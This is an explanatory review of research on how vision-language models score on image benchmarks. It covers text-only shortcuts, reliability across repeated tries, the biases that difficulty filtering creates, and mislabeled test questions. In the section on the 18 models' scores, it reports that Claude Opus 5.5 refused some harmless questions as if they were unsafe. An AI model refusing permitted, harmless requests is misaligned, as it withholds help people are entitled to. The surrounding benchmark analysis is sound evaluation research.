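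The main experiment tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Google's Gemini (2.5 Pro and 3 Pro) on six benchmarks. Three were general (MMMU-Pro and two sets of questions about videos) and three were medical, covering radiology, microscopy and exam-style clinical cases. The models answered every question with the images and again without them. The prompt was the same both times, so it still told the models to answer from the image provided. The researchers then calculated a mirage score:

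mirage score = (accuracy without the image) / (accuracy with the image)

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. The average share kept ranged from 60% to 99% across the six benchmarks, with the medical benchmarks near the high end. On every benchmark, every model's accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them.

The most quoted result concerns ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it outperformed all the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

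This shows that the wording of ReXVQA's questions and options gives away many answers. It is weaker evidence about how the leading models reach their answers, because the small model had trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind and the radiologists had not. Just naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on two of the medical sets, which is some evidence that the large models had learned similar patterns. Gemini's training data may have included public copies of those benchmarks.

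The researchers also tested GPT-5.1 without the image using two prompts. One didn't mention the missing image, and the other said that it had been removed and asked for a best guess. Accuracy was lower with the warning on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did better without the warning in 23 of 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. Earlier audits that asked models to guess may therefore have underestimated how much a model can get from the text. Asadi and colleagues hypothesize that a model uses hidden cues when it responds as if an image were there, but not when it is told to guess. A model might also reason less thoroughly after being told that information is missing.

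Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why training permits this behavior. Training penalizes a model by −ln *p* on each example, where *p* is the probability it gave to the right answer. Suppose a model can give the right answer a probability of 0.9 from the question alone, and using the image would raise this to 1. Using the image then reduces the penalty by only 0.105. If the text instead leaves four equally likely answers, using the image reduces the penalty by 1.386, about 13 times as much. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the average benefit of using the image equals the information it adds about the answer once the question is known. Training therefore gives a model little reward for using the image when the answer is easy to guess from the question. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with a missing image, so they don't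 teach the model to point out that one is missing.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, took the study as confirmation that current models don't understand images, and predicted that jobs such as architect or film editor were probably safe until someone develops entirely new techniques. Asadi and colleagues make a narrower claim. They "do not claim that models never use images", only that scores on common benchmarks often don't show whether a model saw the image or inferred the answer well without it.

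### An audit of 18 benchmarks

*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could answer 23,250 questions from 18 image benchmarks without seeing the images. Five models from different companies, most of them small, cheap versions such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered each question eight times from the text alone. Their accuracy averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. The paper then removed questions on which more than half of the 40 answers were right, or more than 80% for yes/no questions, so one model's lucky guess was not enough to remove a question. This rule removed 9,465 questions, 40.7% of the total.

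Two more filters removed saturated and faulty questions, leaving 15.7% of MMMU and 96.0% of ZeroBench, a set of difficult visual puzzles. The 15.7% understates the share of MMMU questions that need their images, because these two filters removed questions for other reasons. Filtering still affected scores unevenly, as this view predicts. Across 27 models, the average fell from 72.9% to 40.3% on questions from MMMU and MMMU-Pro, but only from 31.1% to 22.5% on visual logic puzzles.

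Filtering hardly changed the order of the models. Their rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.98, and the top three stayed the same. Easy and text-answerable questions had raised nearly every model's score, so MMMU can rank models well and still be a poor measure of any model's visual understanding.

### Correcting the mirage score for chance

The mirage score counts lucky guesses as if the model had worked out the answers from the text. If a model scores 60% without the images and 80% with them on a test with four options per question, its mirage score is 60/80 = 75%. Subtracting the 25% chance level from both scores gives (60 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 64%. In general, the corrected score is (*b* − *c*) / (*s* − *c*), where *b* is accuracy without the images, *s* is accuracy with them and *c* is the chance level.

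The problem is clearest with yes/no questions, which make up all 430 items in the Mirage study's radiology set. A model that scored 90% with the images and guessed at random without them would get a mirage score of 56%, though it had learned nothing from the text.

Asadi and colleagues report how many MMMU-Pro questions three of their models answered without images, which makes it possible to correct those scores. They describe MMMU-Pro as a four-option test, but its standard version has up to ten options, so the table shows both corrections. All figures are percentages.

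| Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected, ten options | Corrected, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 | 67 | 57 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 56 | 45 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 47 | 35 |

Even after the correction, these models could get between a third and two thirds of their MMMU-Pro performance from text. But the finding that text always contributes more than the images no longer holds. For Gemini 3 Pro, the images add 36.4 points, while the text adds 31.8 points above chance with ten options and 19.7 with four.

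Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in the table, also has the lowest mirage score. It scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro with the images and five points lower without them. The improvement therefore probably didn't come from better guessing, though a model would also score lower without images if it more often responded that an image was missing. Refusals can lower scores substantially. GPT-4o scored 3.4% on one set of medical questions with the images removed, far below the 20% expected from guessing, because it often declined to answer.

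Counts of questions that at least one model answered correctly without the image are even more sensitive to luck. Ahmed and colleagues gave five models questions from ten benchmarks. For 61% of the multiple-choice questions, at least one model answered correctly without the image, but five models guessing at random would have reached 70%.

### Whether models use the images they get

A model's accuracy without the picture doesn't show how it answers when it has the picture. A doctor who hears about a cough and a fever could guess pneumonia without an X-ray, but will still look at the X-ray if there is one.

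One way to test whether models use the images is to remove the questions they can answer from text alone. Asadi and colleagues did this with a procedure called B-Clean, which left 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions. None of the three models in the table had answered any of these correctly without the image. With the images, GPT-5.1 answered 67.1% of them correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 72.8%. Scores this high are hard to explain unless the models got a good deal of information from the images.

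Another way is to change the image and keep the text. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, took 40 diagnostic questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and replaced each image with one that made a wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the models rely on learned links between images and answers instead of interpreting the images.

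The same results also show that the images affected GPT-5's answers. The new images made 83.3% of its earlier answers wrong, so if it had ignored the images and repeated those answers, it would have scored at most 16.7%. It scored 51.7%, so it must have changed its answer to match the new image on at least a third of the questions. That is still far from reliable, and 40 questions is a small sample. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the replacement images may have been harder to read.

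### Text that experts use too

A further objection is that reading the text is part of an expert's job. Medical questions usually describe the patient, and doctors use a patient's age, symptoms and history when they interpret a scan. The biology question about the infecting virus would also be easy for a biologist who never looked at the figure. A model that answers this way has shown expertise, but it is a mistake to report its score as evidence of visual understanding.

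The text helps more on some benchmarks than on others. When Gu and colleagues removed the images from two sets of medical questions, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *New England Journal of Medicine* set, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on a set from the medical journal *JAMA*. The *JAMA* questions evidently include enough information about the patient that the image is seldom decisive.

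Some clues, however, are useful only in a test, because a doctor with a real patient has no list of options to work from. Gu and colleagues had clinicians select 175 *New England Journal of Medicine* questions that should be impossible to answer without the image, often just "What is the diagnosis?" with five options. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, well above the 20% expected from guessing. As the researchers replaced more of the wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell, reaching 20% when all four were new. The extra correct answers had therefore come from the original options. For instance, test writers choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, and a model can learn which option the others were built around.

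With the images present, the same change raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the model no longer had to use the image to tell similar diagnoses apart. So the original options gave models an unfair hint when the image was missing, but made the question harder when it was present.

### Image-free accuracy on simple tests

If models do well on expert benchmarks because of text, text should help them less on simple perceptual tests. Some evidence fits this. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of 522 intuitive questions about pictures, a model without the images passed 67 questions at least once in three tries but only four on all three. One question is whether a person in a rowboat passed in front of or behind another boat. The model correctly answered "behind", then changed its answer on the next two tries. Another is which side of a player a puck passed on. The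 model got it right without the picture and wrong on all three tries with it, so the correct answer was presumably luck.

Tests of reading also depend on the image. When Ahmed and colleagues removed the images from DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, average accuracy fell from 89% to 12%. On a set of medical exam questions, it fell only from 43% to 41%, although a limit on answer length probably lowered the score with images.

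However, models can use shortcuts on simple questions too. In *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares models with people on visual questions, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4% with the images and 54.3% without. Every model in that comparison, large or small, scored between 49% and 60% without the images, so that level probably depends more on the questions and answer options than on the models' knowledge.

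Spatial questions generated from templates can be even easier to answer without looking at the image. In CV-Bench, one of the two template-based benchmarks that Brown and colleagues examined, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions where they appear. In the other, VSI-Bench, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". A model can score well on either benchmark by learning such patterns. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 31B answered a five-option question about volume correctly every time without an image, because the fixed layout of the options revealed the answer. On other tasks in the same test, models lost as much as 60 points without the images.

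Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.0% on all of MMMU-Pro, 72.8% on the questions that no model had answered from text, and 49.7% on the children's puzzles in BabyVision. Removing the text-answerable questions closes about eight of the 31 points between the full MMMU-Pro score and the BabyVision score. The comparison is rough, because MMMU-Pro offers more options to guess from and the remaining questions still contain text that narrows the choice. It suggests that overstated expert scores explain some of the gap, but less than half, and that a model can get information from a diagram it has never seen and still fail to follow a line through a tangle of other lines.

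## The view that models can do the simple tasks but not reliably

A third explanation is that the best models have the skills to answer simple questions but don't apply them every time. The main case for it comes from Humanity's First Exam, Google's set of 544 elementary questions. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models "rarely fail elementary tasks from a lack of underlying capability". Given several tries, these models nearly always solve a question or one much like it, but even the best of them doesn't solve every question on every try. On this view, miscounting the coffee mugs is more likely a slip than a missing skill, and a benchmark that allows one try per question can't distinguish the two.

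### Families of four questions

*We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced the exam on 24 November 2026. Its questions come in 136 families of four, each made up of a seed question and three close variants that test the same skill.

Kelly and colleagues first sorted about 500 trial questions into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects, naming colors or following an arrow. They then wrote new seed questions, each testing a single skill. A seed had to be easy to explain, easy for people and startling for a model to fail, criteria they call simplicity, relatability and shock value. Five models from spring 2026 also tried each question four times, and at least one of the 20 answers had to be wrong. This produced 321 seeds.

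The team wrote four variants of each seed by renaming things, reordering the text or changing the picture, and kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. The team dropped six seeds that did not yield enough such variants. The human check removed another 64 families, and an audit for ambiguous pictures, wrong reference answers and unfaithful variants removed 115 more. Finally, the team cut one variant from each remaining family, either a faulty one or the one that was easiest for the models.

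One family of questions uses pictures of words in colored letters. The seed asks for the color of the second letter in every word, and all four people solved it. The three variants, each with its own picture and answer, ask for the color of the third letter of each word on a neon sign, the colors of all the vowels in a phrase, and the color of the second consonant of every word on a whiteboard. All four questions require reading colors off letters, but picking out vowels or consonants takes an extra step. The questions in a family are therefore similar, though not equally hard in every respect.

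### From one try to sixteen

Suppose a model answers correctly 98% of the time, and that its errors are independent, meaning that a wrong answer on one try doesn't change the chance of a wrong answer on the next. The chance of two correct answers in a row is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%, and the chance of 16 in a row is 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%. If a user needs 16 correct answers in a row, a model that looks nearly perfect on a single try will fail to give them more than a quarter of the time.

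The exam measures this directly. A model tries each question *n* = 6 times and gets *c* of the tries right. Pass@k (at least one of *k* tries is right) and pass^k (all *k* are right) then refer to *k* tries drawn at random from the six. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a* (zero if *b* is larger than *a*), the formulas are:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

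pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

With *k* = 4, there are C(6, 4) = 15 ways to draw four of the six tries. If the model got five of the six right, only C(5, 4) = 5 of the 15 draws exclude the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Pass@4 is 100%, because any four tries include a correct one. The table gives the values, in percent, for every possible result.

| Correct tries out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
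|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 83 | 100 | 33 |
| 4 | 67 | 100 | 7 |
| 3 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 33 | 93 | 0 |
| 1 | 17 | 67 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The family versions combine the four questions, numbered *j* = 1 to 4, with four tries at each:

family pass@4 = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − pass@4ⱼ)

family pass^4 = ∏ⱼ pass^4ⱼ

Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the 16 tries is right, and family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 are. Kelly and colleagues average each over the 136 families and call the difference between the averages the Family Reliability Gap. They treat family pass@4 as measuring what a model can do and family pass^4 as measuring what it can be trusted to do.

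### Scores of the 18 models

Family pass@4 was at least 98.5% for all 18 models, but family pass^4 ranged from 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, down to 18.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models. The table shows results for seven of the models, in percent. The last column is pass@1 raised to the sixteenth power, which is what family pass^4 would be if every question were equally hard and all errors were independent.

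| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 | Family pass^4 if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 | 70 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 86.9 | 65 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 85.4 | 60.9 | 25.6 | 1 |
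| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 | 0.2 |

The gaps between models widen under family pass^4, which requires 16 correct answers. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try but by 29.4 points on this measure. Part of that difference is unrelated to sight or reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of its tries, apparently because it mistook harmless questions for unsafe ones. Counting those refusals as correct would raise its family score to 67.4%.

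Every model also did much better than the prediction in the last column. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread evenly over the questions, it would have passed only about 70% of the families, so its errors must have been concentrated on a few questions.

### Steady errors and scattered errors

If a model has a skill but uses it unreliably, we would expect it to get the same question right on some tries and wrong on others. GPT-6.2 Astra rarely does this. Its pass@1 is 97.8% and its pass@4 is 97.9%, so three more tries at each question barely raise its score.

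The model made 73 errors in 3,264 tries, and only one breakdown of those errors fits the published rounded averages. It got 11 questions wrong on all six tries, one wrong on five tries, and two wrong on one try each. It answered the other 530 correctly every time. So 66 of the 73 errors, or 90%, came from questions it never got right.

Kelly and colleagues can still report that GPT-6.2 Astra solved 100% of the families at least once, because family pass@4 requires only one correct answer to any of a family's four questions. A model that always solves three of them and never the fourth scores 100% on family pass@4 and 0% on family pass^4. That is the largest possible reliability gap, even though asking the model again would never change the result. A model guessing blindly among four options would also get at least one of 16 tries right 99% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, run without any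 written reasoning, was right on only 37.9% of single tries and still reached 89.2% on family pass@4. A score near 100% on this measure is therefore weak evidence that a model has the skill a family tests.

The gap between pass@4 and pass^4 on single questions is a better measure of how much a model's answers vary from try to try. It is 0.4 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.2 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 31.0 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so Flash-Lite must have been right on some tries and wrong on others for at least 31% of the questions. The claim that models can do the tasks but not reliably fits the small models much better than the best one. GPT-6.2 Sol falls in between, since it solved slightly more questions than GPT-6.2 Astra at least once but fewer every time. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from questions that a model never solved in six tries, and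 half from questions on which its answers varied.

Users who ask a question several times and take the most common answer can remove errors that a model makes on only some tries, but not errors it makes consistently. For GPT-6.2 Astra, a majority vote over the six tries would have corrected two answers and left 12 wrong.

Kelly and colleagues have a better argument, which doesn't depend on family pass@4. If a model lacked a skill altogether, it should fail all four questions in a family together. Gemini 4 Carbon's pass^4 on single questions is 93.8%. Its family pass^4 would also be 93.8% if its failures were completely bunched into families, and 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, if they were spread over the families at random. The actual figure is 80.5%, close to what random failures would produce. For the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on only one question, and the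 model solved the other three on all six tries. A model that can't name the colors of letters at all could not solve those three so consistently.

This is good evidence against the strongest form of the view that models lack basic skills. It counts less against the weaker form, in which a skill works up to some level of difficulty and then fails. Gemini 3 Pro's results on the BabyVision puzzles fit the weaker form, with 83% on lines through intersections and 13% on tangles. If the four pictures in a family differ in how crowded or blurred they are, a model with a limited skill would fail on the hardest one and succeed on the rest.

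A comparison across models suggests that they tend to fail the same questions. In 122 of the families, at least two models made errors, and in 83 of these a single question accounted for at least half of the wrong tries. In families where at least three models failed, the worst question received 61% of the wrong tries on average, compared with 43% if each model had failed a question at random. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The 18 models got that variant wrong on 78 of 108 tries and made only 11 errors on the other three questions combined. Models from three companies would not all fail on the same picture by chance, so something in the picture or the question must be hard for all of them.

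A mistaken reference answer could also make every model appear to fail the same question. The team audited the variants but had people solve only the seeds. When Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 review the failures, it flagged 3% of the wrong answers as possibly correct or defensible. That is too few to explain the pattern over all 18 models. But GPT-6.2 Astra's score depends on only 14 questions, so two or three mistaken reference answers among them would change it noticeably.

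### The same picture in other words

The exam usually changes the picture, the wording and the answer together, so it can't show which change causes a model to fail. *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition* (Khemlani, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes an older, simpler experiment that changed only the wording. Its computer-drawn scenes, called TableTest, each show objects such as a blender and a cupcake side by side on a table. The team asked about left and right positions in all 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 objects, using eight types of question.

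The study tested three small, openly available models: InstructBLIP, Idefics2 and Llama 3.2. All three had named the objects correctly at least 96% of the time when each object was shown alone. The results are out of date for current models, but the study's design separates sight from wording, unlike that of the newer exam.

Khemlani and colleagues asked models about two objects, A on the left and B on the right. The models were right 89% of the time on average when asked whether A was "to the left of or to the right of" B, but 66% of the time when asked whether A was "to the right of or to the left of" B, which means the same thing. Because the models did better when the correct relation came first, the researchers suspected that they were repeating the first relation mentioned. To test this, they added an irrelevant relation, "inside of", at the start or the end of the list. The models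 did no worse with it at the start, so that explanation failed and the effect remains unexplained.

Llama 3.2 gives the clearest support for the view that a model can have a skill and fail to use it. It scored 98% on the "left or right" questions, and did well regardless of the order of the objects and the relations. It scored 44% when it had to pick a false statement from four options, two of which were false, so random guessing would have given 50%. It scored 26% when it had to fill in both blanks in "The [blank] is to the left of the [blank]". Some part of the model evidently registered which object was on which side, since it could not have scored 98% otherwise. It could also follow the fill-in instruction, since it filled in both blanks correctly 96% of the time when two sentences stating where each object stood replaced the picture.

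InstructBLIP's results support the opposite conclusion. It scored 92% at completing "A is to the [blank] of B" and 12% at completing "B is to the [blank] of A". The 92% alone doesn't show that it knows left from right, because a model that always wrote "left" would score 100% on the first sentence and 0% on the second. InstructBLIP came close to that, and its average, 52%, is about what guessing would give. Success on one version of a question shows a skill only if a fixed habit could not have produced it, which is also why one correct answer in a family of four proves so little.

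Khemlani and colleagues advise against assuming that a model can do a task because it succeeds with one wording of it. Their results show how much the two abilities can differ, at least in models of this size.

### What goes wrong, for models and for people

In Google's exam, errors concentrate in questions with images, whereas a general tendency to slip now and then should produce errors in all kinds of questions. The nine best models passed 83% to 97% of the text-only families on all 16 tries, but only 64% to 89% of those with images. The drop was smallest for GPT-6.2 Astra, at 8.0 points, and largest for Claude Fable 5.1, at 46.4. Longer reasoning also helped much less with images than with text.

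Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 read one failed answer for each of the 1,492 cases in which a model got a question wrong, and name the main cause. The 73% share of visual perception errors comes from these labels. Claude attributed 31% of all wrong answers to misjudged positions, directions or paths, and 23% to miscounts. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause in 84% of cases. The two judges may make the same mistakes, because both are vision-language models and both took the exam, and the team only spot-checked the labels by hand. The 73% also describes weak models more than strong ones, since the four lowest-ranked models gave about half of the wrong answers.

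Of the wrong answers, 40% were nearly right, either off by one or with a single wrong element, including 173 of the 303 counting errors. About 16% involved something partly hidden or overlapping, such as keys bunched on a ring. The models of 2024 also had trouble with overlap when counting circles in BlindTest. In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed the detail that had changed, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition was different. Models make a similar mistake when they answer "five" for any picture that looks like the Olympic rings.

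People make different mistakes from the models. On the 315 candidate seeds, the human volunteers did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%). On the final seeds, the models did best on mathematics and rules (98%) and worst on vision (83%). The human and model figures come from different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable.

Across 19 narrower skills, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. A value of +1 would mean that people and models find the same skills hard in the same order, and −1 that the order is exactly reversed. People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest skills for people and among the hardest for models.

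A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 human errors to the volunteers rather than to flawed questions. Three of the four volunteers left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence, and three of the four named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. The letter mistakes, at least, were lapses, since the volunteers could certainly recognize a capital letter. These mistakes also show that people don't meet the standard the exam sets for models. At their 90.8% accuracy on the final seeds, the volunteers would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time if their errors were independent. Their errors probably aren't independent, and nobody gave them the variants or repeated tries, so the human family pass^4 is unknown.

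Kelly and colleagues checked whether the questions people find hardest were causing the models' failures by looking only at the 86 families whose seed all four people had solved. The reliability gap stayed almost the same, ranging from 7.0 to 80.6 points across the models. Thirteen of the 18 models did worse on these families than on the other 50, so what makes a question hard for the models isn't what makes it hard for people.

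This fits badly with the comparison to a typing error. People slip on long, fiddly tasks that they know how to do, and the best models now seldom fail those. The models' remaining errors are mostly about where things are and how many there are, and GPT-6.2 Astra repeats its errors on nearly every try. Calling such a model unreliable describes its performance over a whole family of questions, but doesn't explain why it keeps failing on one picture in that family. Kelly and colleagues seem to accept this, since the remedies they call for include stronger visual perception as well as more robustness to small changes in a question. Researchers who think the models lack basic visual skills have also been asking for stronger perception.

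## Whether the simple tests are fair to the models

Much of the evidence that models see poorly comes from tests whose makers looked for questions that models get wrong. A low score on such a test may mean that a model sees poorly, or only that the makers searched well. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had very different results on two tests from November 2026. On Humanity's First Exam, Google's set of elementary questions, it solved at least one question in every family of four. On a ByteDance test of questions that adults can answer within a minute, it failed more than a third, even with three tries at each.

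### HumanSightBench

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, has 2,876 short-answer questions. About 71% involve reading text, shapes or charts. The rest cover skills such as counting, telling colors apart, following lines and recognizing mirror images.

Each question had to pass five checks, which the paper calls gates. The wording had to be clear, there had to be exactly one right answer, the image had to contain the evidence for that answer, ordinary people had to be able to find the answer, and the text alone must not give it away. To test whether people could find the answer, three adults who had not seen any model's answers worked on each question independently, and all three had to give the reference answer. They had 60 seconds and could zoom into the original image but not edit it. When they disagreed, the team usually revised the question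 and had it reviewed again, or dropped it. If one person had just made a slip, the question could stay after another review.

Su and colleagues then removed questions that current models had saturated. They point out that this step doesn't determine whether a question is valid. But it does affect the scores, and the paper doesn't specify which models did the screening, how often they had to be right, or how many questions the team removed.

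Eight models tried each remaining question three times, and a ninth, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged the answers. The score is pass@3, the share of questions a model solved at least once. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with 65.6%, followed by Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max with 63.9% and ByteDance's own Seed-Evolving with 58.4%. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.2%, and the weakest model scored 24.0%.

On the 131 counting questions, no model scored above 27.5%. One of them is to count the rings in a picture that have exactly the same color as a marked ring. The reference answer is 106, and GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. In another question, a panda is hidden among zigzag stripes, and GPT-6 Astra called it a cat twice and a tiger once.

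### One model, two results

The table gives GPT-6 Astra's scores on both tests, in percent.

| Test | What counts as a success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's First Exam | At least one of 16 tries at four related questions | 100 |
| Humanity's First Exam | At least one of four tries at one question | 98.0 |
| Humanity's First Exam | A single try | 96.8 |
| Humanity's First Exam, vision families only | All 16 tries at four related questions | 73.9 |
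| HumanSightBench | At least one of three tries at one question | 65.6 |

The 100% comes partly from the generous unit, but the gap is still about 32 points in the fairer comparison, 98.0% against 65.6%. The text-only questions in Google's exam explain little of the gap. Even if every question that GPT-6 Astra failed four times had included an image, the model would have solved about 96% of the image questions.

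Image size is another possible cause. The people who checked HumanSightBench could zoom in, whereas a model gets only what its software passes on. *HumanVQA* tested people on 96 questions from V\*, a test about small details in large photos, with each photo at most 6.7 inches wide and no zoom. They scored 60.6%, although they had only two options to choose from, compared with a published human score of 98.95% on V\*.

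Image size is probably not the main reason for GPT-6 Astra's low score, however. Su and colleagues gave it the original images, but Qwen-3.8-Max scored within 1.7 points of it on resized ones. This is weak evidence, because the two models differ in many other ways and a company's own software may also shrink the images it receives.

The tests also differ in the number of objects to count. Even at 99% accuracy per object, a model would count four coffee mugs correctly 96% of the time but 106 rings only 34% of the time. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found that models undercounted on its eight counting tasks, and that the share they left out grew with the true number. Small numbers are much easier for them. CountBench's pictures show two to ten objects, and in the audit of 18 benchmarks by Yuan and colleagues, current models had saturated 74.1% of the CountBench questions that remained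 after the text-only filter.

Counting is too small a part of HumanSightBench to explain the overall score, though. GPT-6 Astra failed about 990 questions on all three tries, and only about 95 of them were counting questions. Without those questions, its score would be 67.4%. More than half of its failures, about 550, were on text-reading questions, where it scored 58.0%. In one, the letters in a speech bubble spell "cirto", but on all three tries GPT-6 Astra read them as "Grito", the Spanish word for a shout.

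The ring question also raises doubts about how easy the questions are for people. Counting 106 rings in sixty seconds allows a little over half a second per ring, and a person also has to rule out rings of other colors. It is hard to see how three adults all arrived at exactly 106 in that time. The team also instructs reviewers to flag questions that need extensive manual counting, and it is unclear why nobody flagged this one.

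### What filtering does to a score

Suppose a model faces 1,000 simple questions. It always fails 30 of them and answers each of the other 970 correctly 98% of the time, so it scores about 95% on a single try. The test's makers then have the model try every question four times and keep only those it failed at least once.

All 30 steady failures stay. Each of the other questions stays with a probability of 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%, which adds about 75. The model's expected score on these 105 questions is (75 × 0.98) / 105, or about 70%. The table shows, in percent, how this score depends on what the makers score.

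| What the makers score | Full pool | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|
| One new try | 95 | 70 |
| At least one of three new tries | 97 | 72 |
| The same four tries that decided which questions stayed | 95 | 53 |

The model is equally good in both columns, but its score falls because the filter removed most of the questions it can answer. The score falls furthest when the makers reuse the old answers, because every remaining question then has at least one recorded failure.

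A second model could also score 95% on the full pool but always fail a different 30 questions, unrelated to the first model's. It would still score about 95% on the questions kept. The filtered test would then show a 25-point gap between two equally good models, only because the questions were selected using the first model's answers.

This helps explain the high scores in Google's exam, which kept only questions that at least one model from a trial panel had failed. GPT-6 Astra came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting questions, and it evidently didn't share most of the panel's failures. The later quality check did use answers from the models under evaluation, so the selection was not entirely independent of the newer models.

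Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured this effect on real tests, though not on ones with images. If a benchmark keeps the questions that few panel models solve, and scores the same answers it used to choose them, a model's own vote can't raise its score. On a coding benchmark, a member of an eight-model panel scored 4.07 points lower than it would have if an outside model had voted in its place. With 96 members, the difference was 0.39 points. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, it was 6.48 points with eight members and 1.03 with 64. When four of eight votes came from models in one line, non-voting models in that line also scored lower, by 0.66 points on average.

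Su and colleagues don't say how many questions the screening removed, so nobody can calculate its exact effect on HumanSightBench. If it removed as many questions as it kept, and GPT-6 Astra could have solved every one it removed, the model's score on the whole pool would be about 83%. To bring that score up to 98% and account for the whole result, the screening would have had to remove about 47,000 questions, or 94% of the pool. That seems unlikely for questions that people had already checked one by one. The screening probably lowered GPT-6 Astra's score considerably, but the questions must also be harder for it than Google's.

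### Faulty questions

Filtering by difficulty also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. If 10 of the 30 questions that the imaginary model always fails have wrong reference answers, those 10 make up 1% of the full pool but almost 10% of the 105 questions kept. A model that answers them correctly is marked wrong every time, so they look like the hardest questions in the test.

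Yuan and colleagues checked for this by having 12 models from five companies answer each of 23,250 questions from existing benchmarks eight times. Nearly half of the questions (49.7%) were saturated, meaning that average accuracy was above 90%. For 695 questions, no model gave a correct answer in any attempt. Manual checks showed that 27.8% of these, about 193, were faulty because the reference answer was wrong, the question allowed more than one answer, or the scoring program could not recognize a right answer in another form, such as a differently rounded number.

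The team then examined the 8,831 questions that had survived both the text-only filter and the removal of saturated questions. Five models screened them, and human experts reviewed every question the models flagged as faulty. The experts confirmed faults in 1,569 questions, or 17.8%. A hard test built by discarding easy questions is therefore likely to contain many faulty ones too.

One easy way to find questions that may be mislabeled is to look for those on which the models all agree with each other but disagree with the answer key. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) tried this on tests built from photographs and found 837 questions that nearly all models answered against the label. Its audit judged 722 of these to be mislabeled, compared with only six of 218 randomly chosen questions. The paper also estimates that nearly one in ten questions in POPE, a set of yes/no questions about which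 objects a photo contains, has a wrong or ambiguous label.

However, agreement among models doesn't prove that a label is wrong. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) ran three models on MMStar, the benchmark of 1,500 questions chosen because they require their images. On 134 questions, all the models whose answers the software could read chose the same option, which differed from the answer key. These questions made up 14.4% of the fine-grained perception category but only 4% to 7% of the mathematics and reasoning categories.

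That could mean that perception questions have worse labels, or that models share visual mistakes. When two of the three models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with about 27% expected if their errors were unrelated. Degtiarev and colleagues therefore treat the 134 questions only as candidates for human review.

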